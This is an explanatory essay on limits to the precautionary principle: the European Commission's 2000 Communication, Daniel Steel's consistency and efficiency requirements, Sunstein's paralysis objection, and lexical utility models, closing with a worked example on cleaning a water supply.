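# Proportionality, consistency and efficiency requirements on precautionary measures

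## What limits were placed on the precautionary principle, and why?

Under the precautionary principle, a government may not ignore a serious threat merely because the evidence is incomplete. A precautionary measure is an action against a possible harm before science has established how likely or how large the harm is, such as a ban, a lower limit on a pollutant, or a duty to test a product before selling it. The principle began in environmental policy, and much of its appeal comes from cases where governments waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time researchers had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

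The most quoted wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

The Rio wording removes one excuse for doing nothing, but it leaves open how strong the response may be. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives an example in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Suppose that regulators regard arsenic in drinking water as a serious threat and agree that gaps in the science are no reason to wait. They still have to decide whether to allow 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion, and the Rio wording doesn't settle which. The term "cost-effective" is of limited help because cost-effectiveness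 compares what different measures cost to reach a given level of protection. It can identify the cheapest way of getting down to 10 parts per billion, but not whether 10 is the right limit.

Stronger wordings have the same gap. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and agreed on a statement that precautionary measures "should be taken" even without full proof of cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neither wording specifies how plausible a threat must be or what counts as a precautionary measure. A government could cite either one to justify a warning label or a total ban.

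### The disputes behind the Communication

During the 1990s the European Union (EU) and its member states invoked the principle repeatedly, often over food. European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000* (2000) lists the ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis, the ban on imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and arguments over genetically modified crops and the chemicals in children's toys.

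Measures like these keep goods off a market, and the sellers' most damaging charge was that they were disguised protectionism. A government that wants to shelter its own farmers can announce a health worry, and nobody can show that the worry is unfounded while the science remains unsettled. The ban on hormone-treated American beef was the obvious example. But the record was more mixed than the charge suggests. European Voice (1999) reported that the EU had also invoked the principle against dioxin-contaminated chicken from Belgium, a member state, and that France was citing it to keep out British beef. The French case gave the EU its own reason to want rules, since member states could now use precaution against each other inside the single market.

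In 1999 several European officials and ministers called for a clearer definition of the precautionary principle. In March Leon Brittan, then the EU's trade commissioner, told a World Trade Organization (WTO) symposium that precaution was legitimate in matters of environment and health, but that a "general, open-ended precautionary principle" without a definition was dangerous. On 13 April the Council, where ministers of the member states meet, passed a resolution urging the European Commission, the EU's executive, to be guided by the principle even more than before and to develop "clear and effective guidelines" for applying it. In October Romano Prodi, the Commission's new president, told the European Parliament that scientific information is always incomplete. He asked how much concern there must be, "and in whose mind", before a government restricts trade, and how complete knowledge must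 become before it lifts the restriction.

The answer came on 2 February 2000 in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), or the Communication for short. The Commission gave it four aims:

- to outline its own approach to the principle;
- to establish guidelines for applying it;
- to build a common understanding of how to handle risks that science cannot yet fully evaluate;
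- to prevent unwarranted recourse to the principle as a disguised form of protectionism.

The Commission defended the principle as well as limiting it. It insisted that the EU, like any other WTO member, had the right to set whatever level of health and environmental protection it thought appropriate. It was also concerned about public trust, writing in its press release *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000) that recent decisions, and failures to decide, had undermined public confidence because they lacked full scientific support.

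Business and environmental groups both criticised the draft. According to European Voice, American firms in Brussels feared the "politicisation of science", while Christian Hey of the European Environmental Bureau, which speaks for environmental groups, called the demand for a prior risk assessment a "hurdle to swift action". The American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the final text, according to *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*, from the environmental news service edie, but Greenpeace and others still objected to the risk assessment. These reactions are thin evidence about the content of the limits, but they suggest that both sides expected them to restrain regulators more than industry.

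### Whether to act, and how

The European Commission based its guidelines on a distinction between deciding whether to act and deciding what action to take.

An authority can invoke the principle only if potentially dangerous effects have been identified and scientists, after evaluating the available data as completely as they can, still cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The Commission called the decision whether to act "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept. The remaining risk that the authority decides to accept is its chosen level of protection. The Commission counted a decision to do nothing as a response in its own right. If the authority does act, it can fund research or warn the public rather than pass a law.

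The limits attach to the decision about how to act. The Commission set out five general principles and added that they apply to all risk management, precautionary or not, so that scientific uncertainty does not release an authority from the ordinary standards:

- Proportionality: the measure must make it possible to reach the chosen level of protection, without being excessive for that level or aiming at zero risk.
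- Non-discrimination: the authority must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise.
- Consistency: the measure should be comparable in scope and nature to measures already in force in equivalent areas where all the scientific data are available.
- Examination of benefits and costs: the authority must compare the likely consequences of acting and of not acting, in the short and the long term, and must include considerations other than money.
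- Examination of scientific developments: the authority should keep the measure only while the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society, and should review it as new findings arrive.

In its summary, the Commission added a sixth item, that a measure may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, for instance to the manufacturer. In the main text, the Commission separates this from the other five items and presents it as an option for authorities to consider case by case. It is more a feature of some precautionary measures than a limit on them. Environmental groups had wanted it to be a general rule.

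The Commission made the line between deciding whether to act and deciding how to act look somewhat cleaner than it is. An authority that compares action with inaction when deciding how to act may find that inaction is better, which reopens the question of whether to act. The Commission itself told decision-makers to consider the consequences of inaction at both stages. The distinction still matters in practice, because someone who challenges a measure as disproportionate has to take the chosen level of protection largely as given and argue about the means.

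### Guidance with some legal force

The Communication is guidance, not legislation. The European Commission wrote that its guidelines did not modify the EU's founding treaty or the laws made under it, and that they were not the last word. The binding text is the treaty's article on environmental policy, which names the precautionary principle but does not define it. This was Article 174 of the EC Treaty in 2000 and is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. The Council later endorsed the broad lines of the Communication in a resolution, the text of which Agence Europe published. The ministers restated the conditions and made one more precise: where several measures would give the same protection, authorities should choose the one that restricts trade least.

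Guidance can still bind the body that issues it. The leading statement is in the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed. The judges held that EU institutions may set guidelines for themselves in a communication, provided the guidelines do not depart from the treaty. Courts will then apply the principle of equal treatment to check whether a disputed measure is consistent with those guidelines.

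At least one of the five principles has since been decisive in a court case. The General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018) reports that the judges annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission had not first compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting. They called this omission a breach of the precautionary principle. On that reading, the principle includes a duty to examine consequences, rather than this being only advice on how to apply it.

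### Steel's account

Steel took up the question of limits because of a logical objection to the precautionary principle. Critics argue that the principle is trivial if it means only that nobody should demand certainty before taking precautions, and self-defeating if it requires precaution against every plausible and serious threat, since regulations carry risks too. Other writers had replied that precautions should be proportionate. Steel agreed but thought they had stated this too vaguely to answer the objection, so he set out to make it precise.

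Steel starts from a rule he calls the meta-precautionary principle, which says that when an environmental threat is serious, decision-makers may not cite uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing. This is close to the Rio Declaration's version. It is "meta" because it restricts the rules regulators may use to choose a precaution, such as an arsenic limit, but does not choose the precaution itself. It excludes any rule that would let scientific uncertainty prevent regulators from acting. The review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of relying exclusively on cost-benefit analysis, under which regulators may act only after someone has shown that a precaution's expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

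Concrete recommendations come from what Steel calls versions of the precautionary principle. Each version specifies a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how well supported it must be), and a recommended precaution (what to do if the threat meets both conditions). For example, a version for drinking water might read, "If there is some scientific evidence that arsenic at the present limit causes cancer, lower the limit to 10 parts per billion."

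Steel deliberately leaves the blanks adjustable and contrasts two ways of filling them. The first version justifies banning an activity on the mere possibility that it will lead to irreversible harm. The second requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and its remedy is to substitute an alternative if that is feasible. Both are precautionary, but a regulator who followed the first would ban far more.

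A version of the principle can also be unclear because its terms are undefined. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that Steel uses words such as "catastrophic" without defining them. Steel treats the harms of climate change as catastrophic and the cost of an effective carbon tax, between 1 and 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050, as not catastrophic. Most readers will agree with both judgements, but the reviewer's point is that agreement on easy cases gives regulators no basis for judging the hard ones, where they would need help.

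The last part of Steel's account is proportionality, the familiar idea that the aggressiveness of a precaution should correspond to the plausibility and severity of the threat. Steel replaces this idea with two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that, among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, regulators prefer the less costly. Cost therefore matters only after a precaution has passed the consistency test. The meta-precautionary principle also applies here, so nobody may use the comparison of costs as a reason for endless delay.

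These requirements can rule a measure out altogether. Steel illustrates this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, as an example of preemptive war. If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend the invasion in those circumstances, nobody can justify it as a precaution.

### Same words, different requirements

The two lists share the words "proportionality" and "consistency", and in both cases the shared word is misleading.

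| | European Commission (2000) | Steel (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Fit between the measure and the chosen level of protection | The heading that covers consistency and efficiency |
| Consistency | Fit between the measure and earlier measures in similar cases | No conflict between the precaution and the version that recommends it |
| Costs | Examination of the benefits and costs of action and inaction | Efficiency: the less costly of the consistently recommended precautions |
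| Equal treatment | Non-discrimination | No separate requirement |
| Change over time | Review as science develops | No separate requirement |

Calling the Commission's requirement "consistency with earlier measures" and the other "Steel's consistency" helps keep them apart, because a measure can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an authority bans a softening chemical in baby toys but permits a near-identical chemical with the same evidence against it. If the ban causes no serious harm of its own, it passes Steel's test, which concerns only the ban and the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it. But it does badly on consistency with earlier measures and on non-discrimination. Now suppose the authority bans both chemicals, as it has banned others like them, and manufacturers switch to a substitute with equally strong evidence of equally serious harm. The ban is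 consistent with earlier measures but seems to fail Steel's test, because the version of the principle used to justify it could also be used to reject it.

The Commission and Steel judge proportionality by comparing the measure with different things. The Commission compares it with a target that politicians have already chosen. Steel compares it first with the threat and then, in his two exact requirements, with its own side effects and with cheaper precautions. The Commission comes closest to this last requirement, which Steel calls efficiency, where it told authorities under the heading of proportionality to consider less restrictive alternatives that would give equivalent protection. But the least restrictive measure is not always the least costly, since a subsidy for safer products restricts nobody and may cost the public more than a ban.

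## Can a precaution fail the principle that recommends it?

Critics argue that the precautionary principle defeats itself because precautions have dangers of their own. Farmers who lose one pesticide may turn to a worse one, and a country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection in 2002, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made it famous, above all in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Steel's consistency requirement is a reply to it.

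### The paralysis argument

Sunstein aimed his argument at strong versions of the principle. In *Laws of Fear*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he took these to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. But every option, including doing nothing, carries some possible risk of that kind, so a regulator who applied the principle to all the options would have to reject all of them. For this reason, Sunstein (2003) called the principle "literally paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. His objection was that it "leads in no direction at all", not that it was too strict.

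Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, takes his examples from policy disputes. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems and human health, but keeping them off the market might deprive people of more nutritious food. A nuclear plant might have a catastrophic accident, but a country without nuclear power will depend more on coal, which warms the climate and pollutes the air. Naval exercises might injure marine mammals, but the US government says that suspending them could weaken its military readiness. People on either side of these disputes could cite the strong precautionary principle. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at a few of the risks and ignore the rest.

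Sunstein anticipated the objection that nobody takes "possible risk" so literally. He reads the principle as requiring a minimum of scientific plausibility, so one person's claim of danger isn't enough. The risks of coal easily meet that requirement.

The economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein was attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall found that the argument assumes, without saying so, that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most formulations of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the danger lay mostly on one side. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a regulator can still face a choice, such as nuclear power or coal, in which both options give serious grounds for worry.

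Steel also thinks that risk trade-off analysis, the study of the dangers that regulation itself creates, is biased because its practitioners look for the unintended harms of regulation and overlook the unintended benefits. Manson, reviewing Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, answered that this is a fault of the practitioners, not the method. That seems right, since an analyst can also count benefits such as the cleaner air that results from burning less coal to slow global warming.

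### Replies that leave the conflict in place

Defenders of the principle had offered several answers before Steel's book, and Steel thinks that none of them is adequate as it stands.

A common response is to add a de minimis condition, a fixed level of evidence that a threat must reach before the principle applies. This excludes far-fetched threats. But if the side effects of a precaution also reach that level, the principle still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

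The philosopher Per Sandin proposed that each use of the principle has a context in which one danger is salient. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the danger is infection, and the prescription is a precaution against it. The spread of resistant bacteria belongs to another context, so no contradiction arises. Steel answers that there is no good reason to decide in a context that leaves out a plausible and significant harm. A hospital should consider antibiotic resistance when it sets its prescribing policy. If people avoid the contradiction only by ignoring side effects, Sunstein's diagnosis was correct.

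Others hoped to support precaution by appealing to the common moral view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to help. Steel points out that this view counts against precaution. A government that restricts a toxic chemical is acting, so it does any harm the restriction causes, while its reason for the restriction, protecting the public, falls under the weaker duty to help.

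Stephen Gardiner avoided the contradiction by narrowing the principle. His version applies only where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, taking it requires minimal sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. This version is coherent, but hardly anyone needs a principle to decide to avert a catastrophe at almost no sacrifice, and most disputes over environmental policy involve harder trade-offs.

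Steel is most sympathetic to writers who appealed to proportionality, though he found them vague. They pointed out that regulators can choose a milder remedy than a ban. However, a milder remedy can also have serious side effects.

### How Steel's test works

Steel's proposal is to apply the same standard to the precaution as to the activity. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle?*, reports his procedure for choosing a version of the principle. The regulator selects a safety target and defines the harm condition as a failure to meet it, then selects the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent version. Spelled out, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

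1. Fix the harm condition, for example "a catastrophe".
2. Start with a very undemanding knowledge condition, such as "it is possible".
3. Apply both conditions to the activity. If the activity meets them, the version recommends the precaution.
4. Apply the same two conditions to the precaution. If the precaution meets them too, the version also recommends against it and the regulator cannot use that version to justify it.
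5. In that case, raise the knowledge condition or change the precaution, and test again.

Steel illustrates the test with climate policy. The activity is the emission of greenhouse gases, and the precaution is a carbon tax large enough to reduce emissions substantially. Suppose the knowledge condition requires only that a harm be possible. Continued emissions could lead to catastrophe, so this version of the principle recommends against them. But a carbon tax could also lead to economic collapse, and the collapse to war. Since nobody has to show that this is likely, or even explain how it would happen, the same version forbids the tax too.

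Now suppose the knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism, as in a version of the principle that Steel favours, according to Boyer (2019) in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*. Climate science describes such mechanisms for harm from emissions. Steel finds little basis for predicting that the tax would cause an economic catastrophe, given its estimated cost of at most 3.5 per cent of world output. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, a loss of that size means reaching a given level of output a little over a year late.

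| Knowledge condition | Do emissions meet it? | Does a carbon tax meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility | Yes | Yes | The version forbids its own remedy |
| Scientifically plausible mechanism | Yes | No | The version recommends the tax |
| Conclusive proof of catastrophe | No | No | The version recommends nothing |

The last row shows why Steel wants the least demanding condition that works. A version that requires conclusive proof never contradicts itself, but it lets uncertainty prevent any action, which his meta-precautionary principle rules out.

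A little notation makes it clearer why raising the knowledge condition can help. Suppose that regulators could rank evidence on a single scale, from weak to strong. Let *a* be the strength of the evidence that the activity would lead to the harm, *p* the strength of the evidence that the precaution would lead to an equally serious harm, and *k* the strength that the knowledge condition demands. The version recommends the precaution without also recommending against it when

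*p* < *k* ≤ *a*.

Raising *k* can only remove recommendations, so it never creates a new conflict. If *p* is lower than *a*, the recommendation against the precaution is removed first. If *p* is as high as *a*, no value of *k* will work. A precaution can therefore pass the test only if the evidence that it would cause harm of the specified severity is weaker than the evidence that the activity would. Real evidence doesn't fit so neatly on one scale, but this comparison is the core of Steel's answer to Sunstein. Risks on both sides paralyse a regulator only if the evidence for them is about equally good.

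### When no remedy passes

Sometimes the evidence that a precaution would prevent harm is about as good as the evidence that it would cause harm. For example, a country might ban nuclear power and replace it with coal. If the harm condition is a catastrophe and the knowledge condition is a plausible mechanism, opponents of nuclear power can point to reactor accidents and its defenders to climate change. Raising the knowledge condition may not determine which side the principle supports.

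The regulator can still change the remedy. Stricter safety rules for reactors wouldn't increase coal use nearly as much as a ban would, and a plan to replace nuclear plants with solar power might avoid the increase altogether. Sunstein grants that governments can encourage alternatives such as solar. Changing the remedy is often more useful than raising the knowledge condition, because it addresses the side effect itself rather than just excluding it from consideration. If several remedies meet the consistency requirement, Steel's efficiency requirement favours the least costly.

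If no remedy passes under any acceptable version of the principle, the government can't defend a measure as a precaution. It may still have other grounds for the measure, such as a favourable cost-benefit analysis.

It is less clear what a failure shows about the version. Steel holds that his requirement would eliminate versions that ban everything. The philosopher Christian Munthe disagrees. In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015), he argues that consistency is a condition on precautions, so a failure shows only that a given version cannot justify a given measure. A version that condemned every remedy would be useless in practice but might still be correct, just as "do not needlessly torture unicorns" is a correct rule that nobody has occasion to follow. Munthe wants a separate requirement that a plausible principle not systematically ban all the options.

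This dispute makes no difference to a regulator with one measure in mind, because the version is no use to them either way. It matters more when people disagree about which version to adopt. Munthe concludes that Steel's requirements give little help in settling that disagreement. This seems a little harsh, because the procedure does select a knowledge condition once somebody has fixed the harm condition and the remedy, although it gives no help in choosing the harm condition.

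### What counts as a catastrophe?

The carbon tax passes only because Steel doesn't classify its costs as catastrophic. The argument therefore depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and Manson complains that Steel doesn't define the term. Manson asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe, and how anyone is to compare the two.

The passages that Manson quotes suggest that Steel uses two measures of harm. Steel calls the effects of climate change catastrophic because "many millions of people could suffer severely harmful outcomes". He says the cost of the tax is not catastrophic because it is a small percentage of world output. But a small loss in world output can be severe for some of the people who bear it. If a badly designed tax raised the price of fuel and food for a billion poor people, many millions of them might suffer severely harmful outcomes while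 world output hardly changed. Steel's consistency requirement means that the same harm condition must apply to climate change and to the tax. If we count people severely harmed, the tax may well still pass, particularly if governments return the revenue to poor households, but an estimate of world output doesn't establish that.

The cost estimate also doesn't settle whether the knowledge condition is met, because the estimate covers what economists expected an effective tax to cost, while the condition concerns whether there is a plausible mechanism by which things could go much worse. Someone who fears collapse and war could accept the estimate and still describe such a mechanism, perhaps involving trade disputes and riots over fuel prices. Steel could reply that this mechanism is not *scientifically* plausible, which is reasonable for a carbon tax. In other cases, much will depend on who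 decides which mechanisms are scientifically plausible.

Replacing "catastrophic" with "irreversible" doesn't help much. Manson observes that Steel uses "irreversible damage" to mean damage that takes a long time to recover from, and asks how long is too long.

### Can a regulator tailor the version?

Since Steel lets regulators adjust the knowledge and harm conditions, they might adjust them until the test gives the result they want. Munthe warns that there are "innumerable ways" to set these conditions so that measures pass, and that they lead to radically different measures.

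The harm condition is easier to manipulate than the knowledge condition, because Steel's procedure fixes the knowledge condition at the lowest level that passes. Suppose a government wants to replace its nuclear plants with coal plants and defines the harm as a major release of radiation from a reactor. Coal plants cannot cause one, so the closure of the nuclear plants passes however much damage the coal does. If the government defines the harm as a million early deaths from any cause, it has to consider the evidence about coal. Steel's first step seems to allow the narrower definition, since the government chooses the safety target and "no reactor accidents" is a safety target.

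Steel's answer to Sandin suggests a way to block this move. If nobody may ignore antibiotic resistance when deciding about antibiotics, nobody should be able to ignore it by writing a harm condition that mentions only infections. The test would then also need to require that the harm condition specify how bad an outcome is, not what kind of outcome it is. But that rule makes Manson's objection more pressing. A broad harm condition is harder to rig than a narrow one but less clear, because it requires regulators to compare deaths, lost income and damaged ecosystems on a common standard, which Steel doesn't supply.

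Steel leaves the value judgements in the harm condition to public deliberation. Rechnitzer reports that the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols considers this a "major weakness", and suggests Steel would probably reply that cost-benefit analysis doesn't define a benefit either, yet people still use it. This is a fair defence of the principle as a tool, but it also means that the value of passing the test depends on the quality of the harm condition. Hartzell-Nichols prefers several precautionary principles, each of which applies to a particular kind of threat and expresses a particular obligation. Each would be consistent on its own, but they could conflict with one another, which would bring back Sunstein's problem and leave officials to weigh the principles.

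Boyer's review suggests another check on tailoring. Steel defends precaution by arguing from history that governments have often acted too late on serious environmental problems and have seldom rushed into harmful and unnecessary regulation. Boyer notes that this record supports a fairly specific version of the principle, which covers public policy on health or environmental catastrophes that have a plausible mechanism. But Steel allows other harm and knowledge conditions, and applies the principle to preemptive war and to riding a motorcycle without a helmet. A regulator who moves far from the historically supported version may still pass the consistency test, but will need another argument for taking precautions at all.

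### Weighing one catastrophe against another

In the 2014 test, a side effect that meets the harm and knowledge conditions rules out the precaution, even if the precaution would prevent a much more likely catastrophe. Steel later worked on a model without this feature. In *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) address the objection that the principle cannot explain how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophic and ordinary risks. They extend a formal model based on lexical utilities, which the philosopher Paul Bartha had helped to develop. The term "lexical" refers to the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

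Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the simplest form of the model. It has two utility functions. The first, *u*₁, is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of *u*₁ for an option is therefore just the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign:

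EU₁(A) = −P(catastrophe | A).

The rule is to choose B over A if EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or if the two are equal and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A). This means choosing the option with the lower probability of catastrophe and considering ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of climate catastrophe is 10 per cent without the carbon tax. The tax reduces it to 4 per cent but adds a 1 per cent chance of economic collapse. The total with the tax is 5 per cent, which is lower than 10 per cent, so the rule selects the tax. Under the "mere possibility" version in the 2014 test, the 1 per cent chance of collapse would have been enough to block the tax, whereas here it only counts against it.

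When several equally bad catastrophes could all occur, Steel and Bartha's model recommends minimising the expected number of them. Cutting the probability of one catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent is then better than cutting that of another from 2 to 1 per cent. For "terminal" catastrophes, such as human extinction, after which nothing that happens makes any difference, the model instead recommends minimising the probability that any occurs. The two rules can give very different priorities. Suppose one catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of occurring and another, independently, has a 50 per cent chance. Cutting the second risk to 40 per cent lowers the expected number of catastrophes by 0.1, but it lowers the probability of at least one by only one percentage point, from 95 to 94 per cent.

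This answers Sunstein better than the 2014 test does in one respect, because risks on both sides no longer produce a contradiction. But it requires more information, since someone must judge which option has the lower probability of catastrophe. It also gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, so no ordinary benefit, however large, can justify even the smallest increase in that probability.

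The model's defenders had a reason to accept this. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), H. Orri Stefánsson had argued that versions of the principle that do allow such trade-offs either produce circular preferences or give different advice depending on whether a regulator considers decisions one at a time or together. For instance, a regulator might approve each chemical in a set but have to reject the whole set, even though the chemicals don't interact. Stefánsson acknowledges that other decision rules can have the second problem too.

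In his 2024 paper, Stefánsson replies to the lexical model. In his example, a government is deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown at most 999 more patients will need intensive care, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then an unreliable expert says the number will be 1,000, which the government has defined as catastrophic. (The figures are illustrative; Stefánsson writes *x* − 1 and *x*.) The model implies that if there is any chance the expert is right, no economic gain, however large, could justify staying open, even though his estimate is only one patient higher.

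The natural response, that the threshold is vague and no single patient turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, leads to a cycle. The government could accept one more patient for some further economic gain, and then another, until the number is clearly catastrophic. At that point the model ranks the original policy above the final one. The government could break the cycle by declaring that for some pairs of policies neither is permissible, but it would then be paralysed again.

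Stefánsson finds the same pattern in small probabilities. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy humanity. The safety review found no danger, since nature had produced similar collisions many times. Still, Stefánsson doubts that anyone could justifiably be 100 per cent certain, and under the lexical rule any remaining doubt would have stopped the experiment. A de minimis threshold only moves the problem, because one more dissenting professor might push the probability just above it. Steel's older test probably handles this case better, because a threat doesn't count if scientists have good grounds to reject its mechanism, however many professors repeat the claim. But the test gives no answer when both sides have a plausible mechanism, which is when regulators would most want one.

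Stefánsson presents these results as theoretical drawbacks, not as a reason to abandon the model. They depend on artificially exact predictions, and he allows that officials who use the model may do better than those who try to calculate expected utilities from probabilities they don't have. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2025) develop the model further in *Reasonable Precaution or Unjust Discrimination?*, where they apply a more general form, which includes traditional expected utility theory as a special case, to moral choices. The lockdown problem doesn't arise for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, and Stefánsson is willing to treat extinction as one of these. For harms that come in degrees, such as deaths or lost income, someone still has to decide how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

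## How can precautions be compared on cost when probabilities are unknown?

More than one remedy often passes Steel's consistency test, and their costs can differ greatly. If regulators knew how much each remedy would lower the probability of harm, they could judge whether extra protection was worth the extra money. Precautionary measures are for cases where nobody knows this with confidence. Steel's efficiency requirement lets regulators compare costs with less information.

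### What efficiency compares

Steel defines efficiency as the requirement that "among those precautions that can be consistently recommended, the less costly should be preferred." A precaution that fails the consistency test therefore cannot be recommended on the grounds of its low cost.

Under the efficiency requirement, regulators also compare precautions only with each other, not with doing nothing, because the version of the precautionary principle they are applying has already recommended some action. A high cost is therefore no reason to do nothing unless it is high enough to meet the harm condition, in which case the precaution fails the consistency test.

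Not every formulation of the precautionary principle limits costs. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, whereas the risk analyst Terje Aven's formulation requires people either to take precautions or to give up the activity, with no such restriction. Steel's requirement is closer to Rio's. It also resembles the necessity test that courts apply, although that test favours the least restrictive measure, not the cheapest.

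### Four ways to clean a water supply

Suppose a city finds an industrial solvent in its tap water. There is some scientific evidence that the solvent causes cancer, but nobody can say how likely this is at the levels in the water. The city has four options. The figures are invented, costs are in millions of euros a year, and "protection" means how much less solvent people would drink.

| Option | Cost | Protection |
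|---|---|---|
| A: bottled water for infants and pregnant women | 2 | Low |
| B: carbon filters at the treatment works | 5 | High |
| C: a pipeline from another valley | 9 | High |
| D: a filter in every kitchen | 9 | Medium |

Assume all four pass the consistency test. A fifth option, a chemical that breaks down the solvent, would cost only 1 million, but there is equally good evidence that its by-products cause cancer. It fails the consistency test, so its price is irrelevant.

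B removes C from consideration because it gives the same protection for less money. It also removes D, since it gives more protection for less money. In the language of decision theory, B dominates both. If *c* is an option's cost and *s* its rank for protection, Y dominates X when

*c*(Y) ≤ *c*(X) and *s*(Y) ≥ *s*(X),

and at least one of the two is a strict inequality.

A and B remain. A is cheaper and B protects people better, so neither dominates the other. Read literally, Steel's sentence selects A, because it mentions cost and not protection. But on that reading regulators would always have to choose the most trivial measure that passed the consistency test, and a leaflet costs less than almost anything. The sentence makes more sense together with the procedure that Rechnitzer describes, in which the regulator begins by choosing a safety target. The city should then choose the cheapest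 option that meets the target:

minimise *c*(X) among the options with *s*(X) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the level of protection required. If the city requires high protection, the answer is B. If it requires only low protection, the answer is A. If it requires medium protection the answer is still B, which does better than D for less money. C and D lose whatever the target is, but efficiency gives no help in choosing the target, and the choice between A and B depends on that.

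### What cost-benefit analysis adds

So far the city has looked only at cost-effectiveness, which takes the level of protection as given. Cost-benefit analysis also puts a value on the protection itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analysts usually estimate what people would pay for a benefit or what compensation they would accept for a loss, even for a human life or an undamaged environment. They then weight each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* summarises the standard rule as choosing the course of action with the highest probability-weighted sum.

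For the water supply, let *H* be the money value of the harm and *r* the amount by which an option reduces its probability in a given year. The option's expected net benefit is

*rH* − *c*.

The city can compare B with C by subtracting one net benefit from the other. If both reduce the probability equally, the terms with *r* and *H* cancel, and B's net benefit is 4 million euros higher. The city doesn't need to know how likely cancer is or what monetary value to put on a case. B's net benefit is also at least 4 million euros higher than D's, because B reduces the probability by at least as much as D does.

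The comparison between B and A is different. B is better only if

(*r*_B − *r*_A)*H* > 3.

If the harm is valued at 1 billion euros, B must reduce its annual probability by over 0.3 percentage points more than A does, and if it is valued at 300 million, by over 1 percentage point more. The city cannot settle this because it lacks estimates of both the probabilities and the value of the harm.

So a cost-benefit analyst would also reject C and D, but the efficiency requirement rules them out using far less information. Unlike efficiency, cost-benefit analysis also lets a regulator choose between A and B, or conclude that none of the options is worth the money. Steel objects to relying exclusively on cost-benefit analysis, but a regulator with trustworthy figures could use efficiency to shorten the list and cost-benefit analysis to choose from what is left.

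### When costs are hard to rank

The example assumed that the city knows what each option costs, but usually it would have only a range. If engineers expect B to cost between 4 and 7 million and C between 8 and 11 million, B is still cheaper, because its highest estimate is below C's lowest.

Options can sometimes be ranked even when their cost ranges overlap. For example, B might cost between 4 and 10 million and C between 7 and 13 million, with the whole spread due to the price of electricity, since both need a lot of pumping. B would then cost 4 million and C 7 million with cheap electricity, and 10 and 13 million with expensive electricity, so B is 3 million cheaper either way. Comparing the options under the same conditions is therefore better than comparing their ranges.

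The ranking fails when the cheaper option depends on the conditions. The filters might cost 3 million if the carbon lasts and 12 million if it clogs, while the pipeline costs 9 million in either case. The city then can't tell which is more efficient without judging how likely the carbon is to clog. Steel's warning against using cost comparisons as grounds for continual delay matters most here. Both options would protect people well, so the city can pick either one. Leaving the solvent in the water for years while consultants study filters would be much harder to defend.

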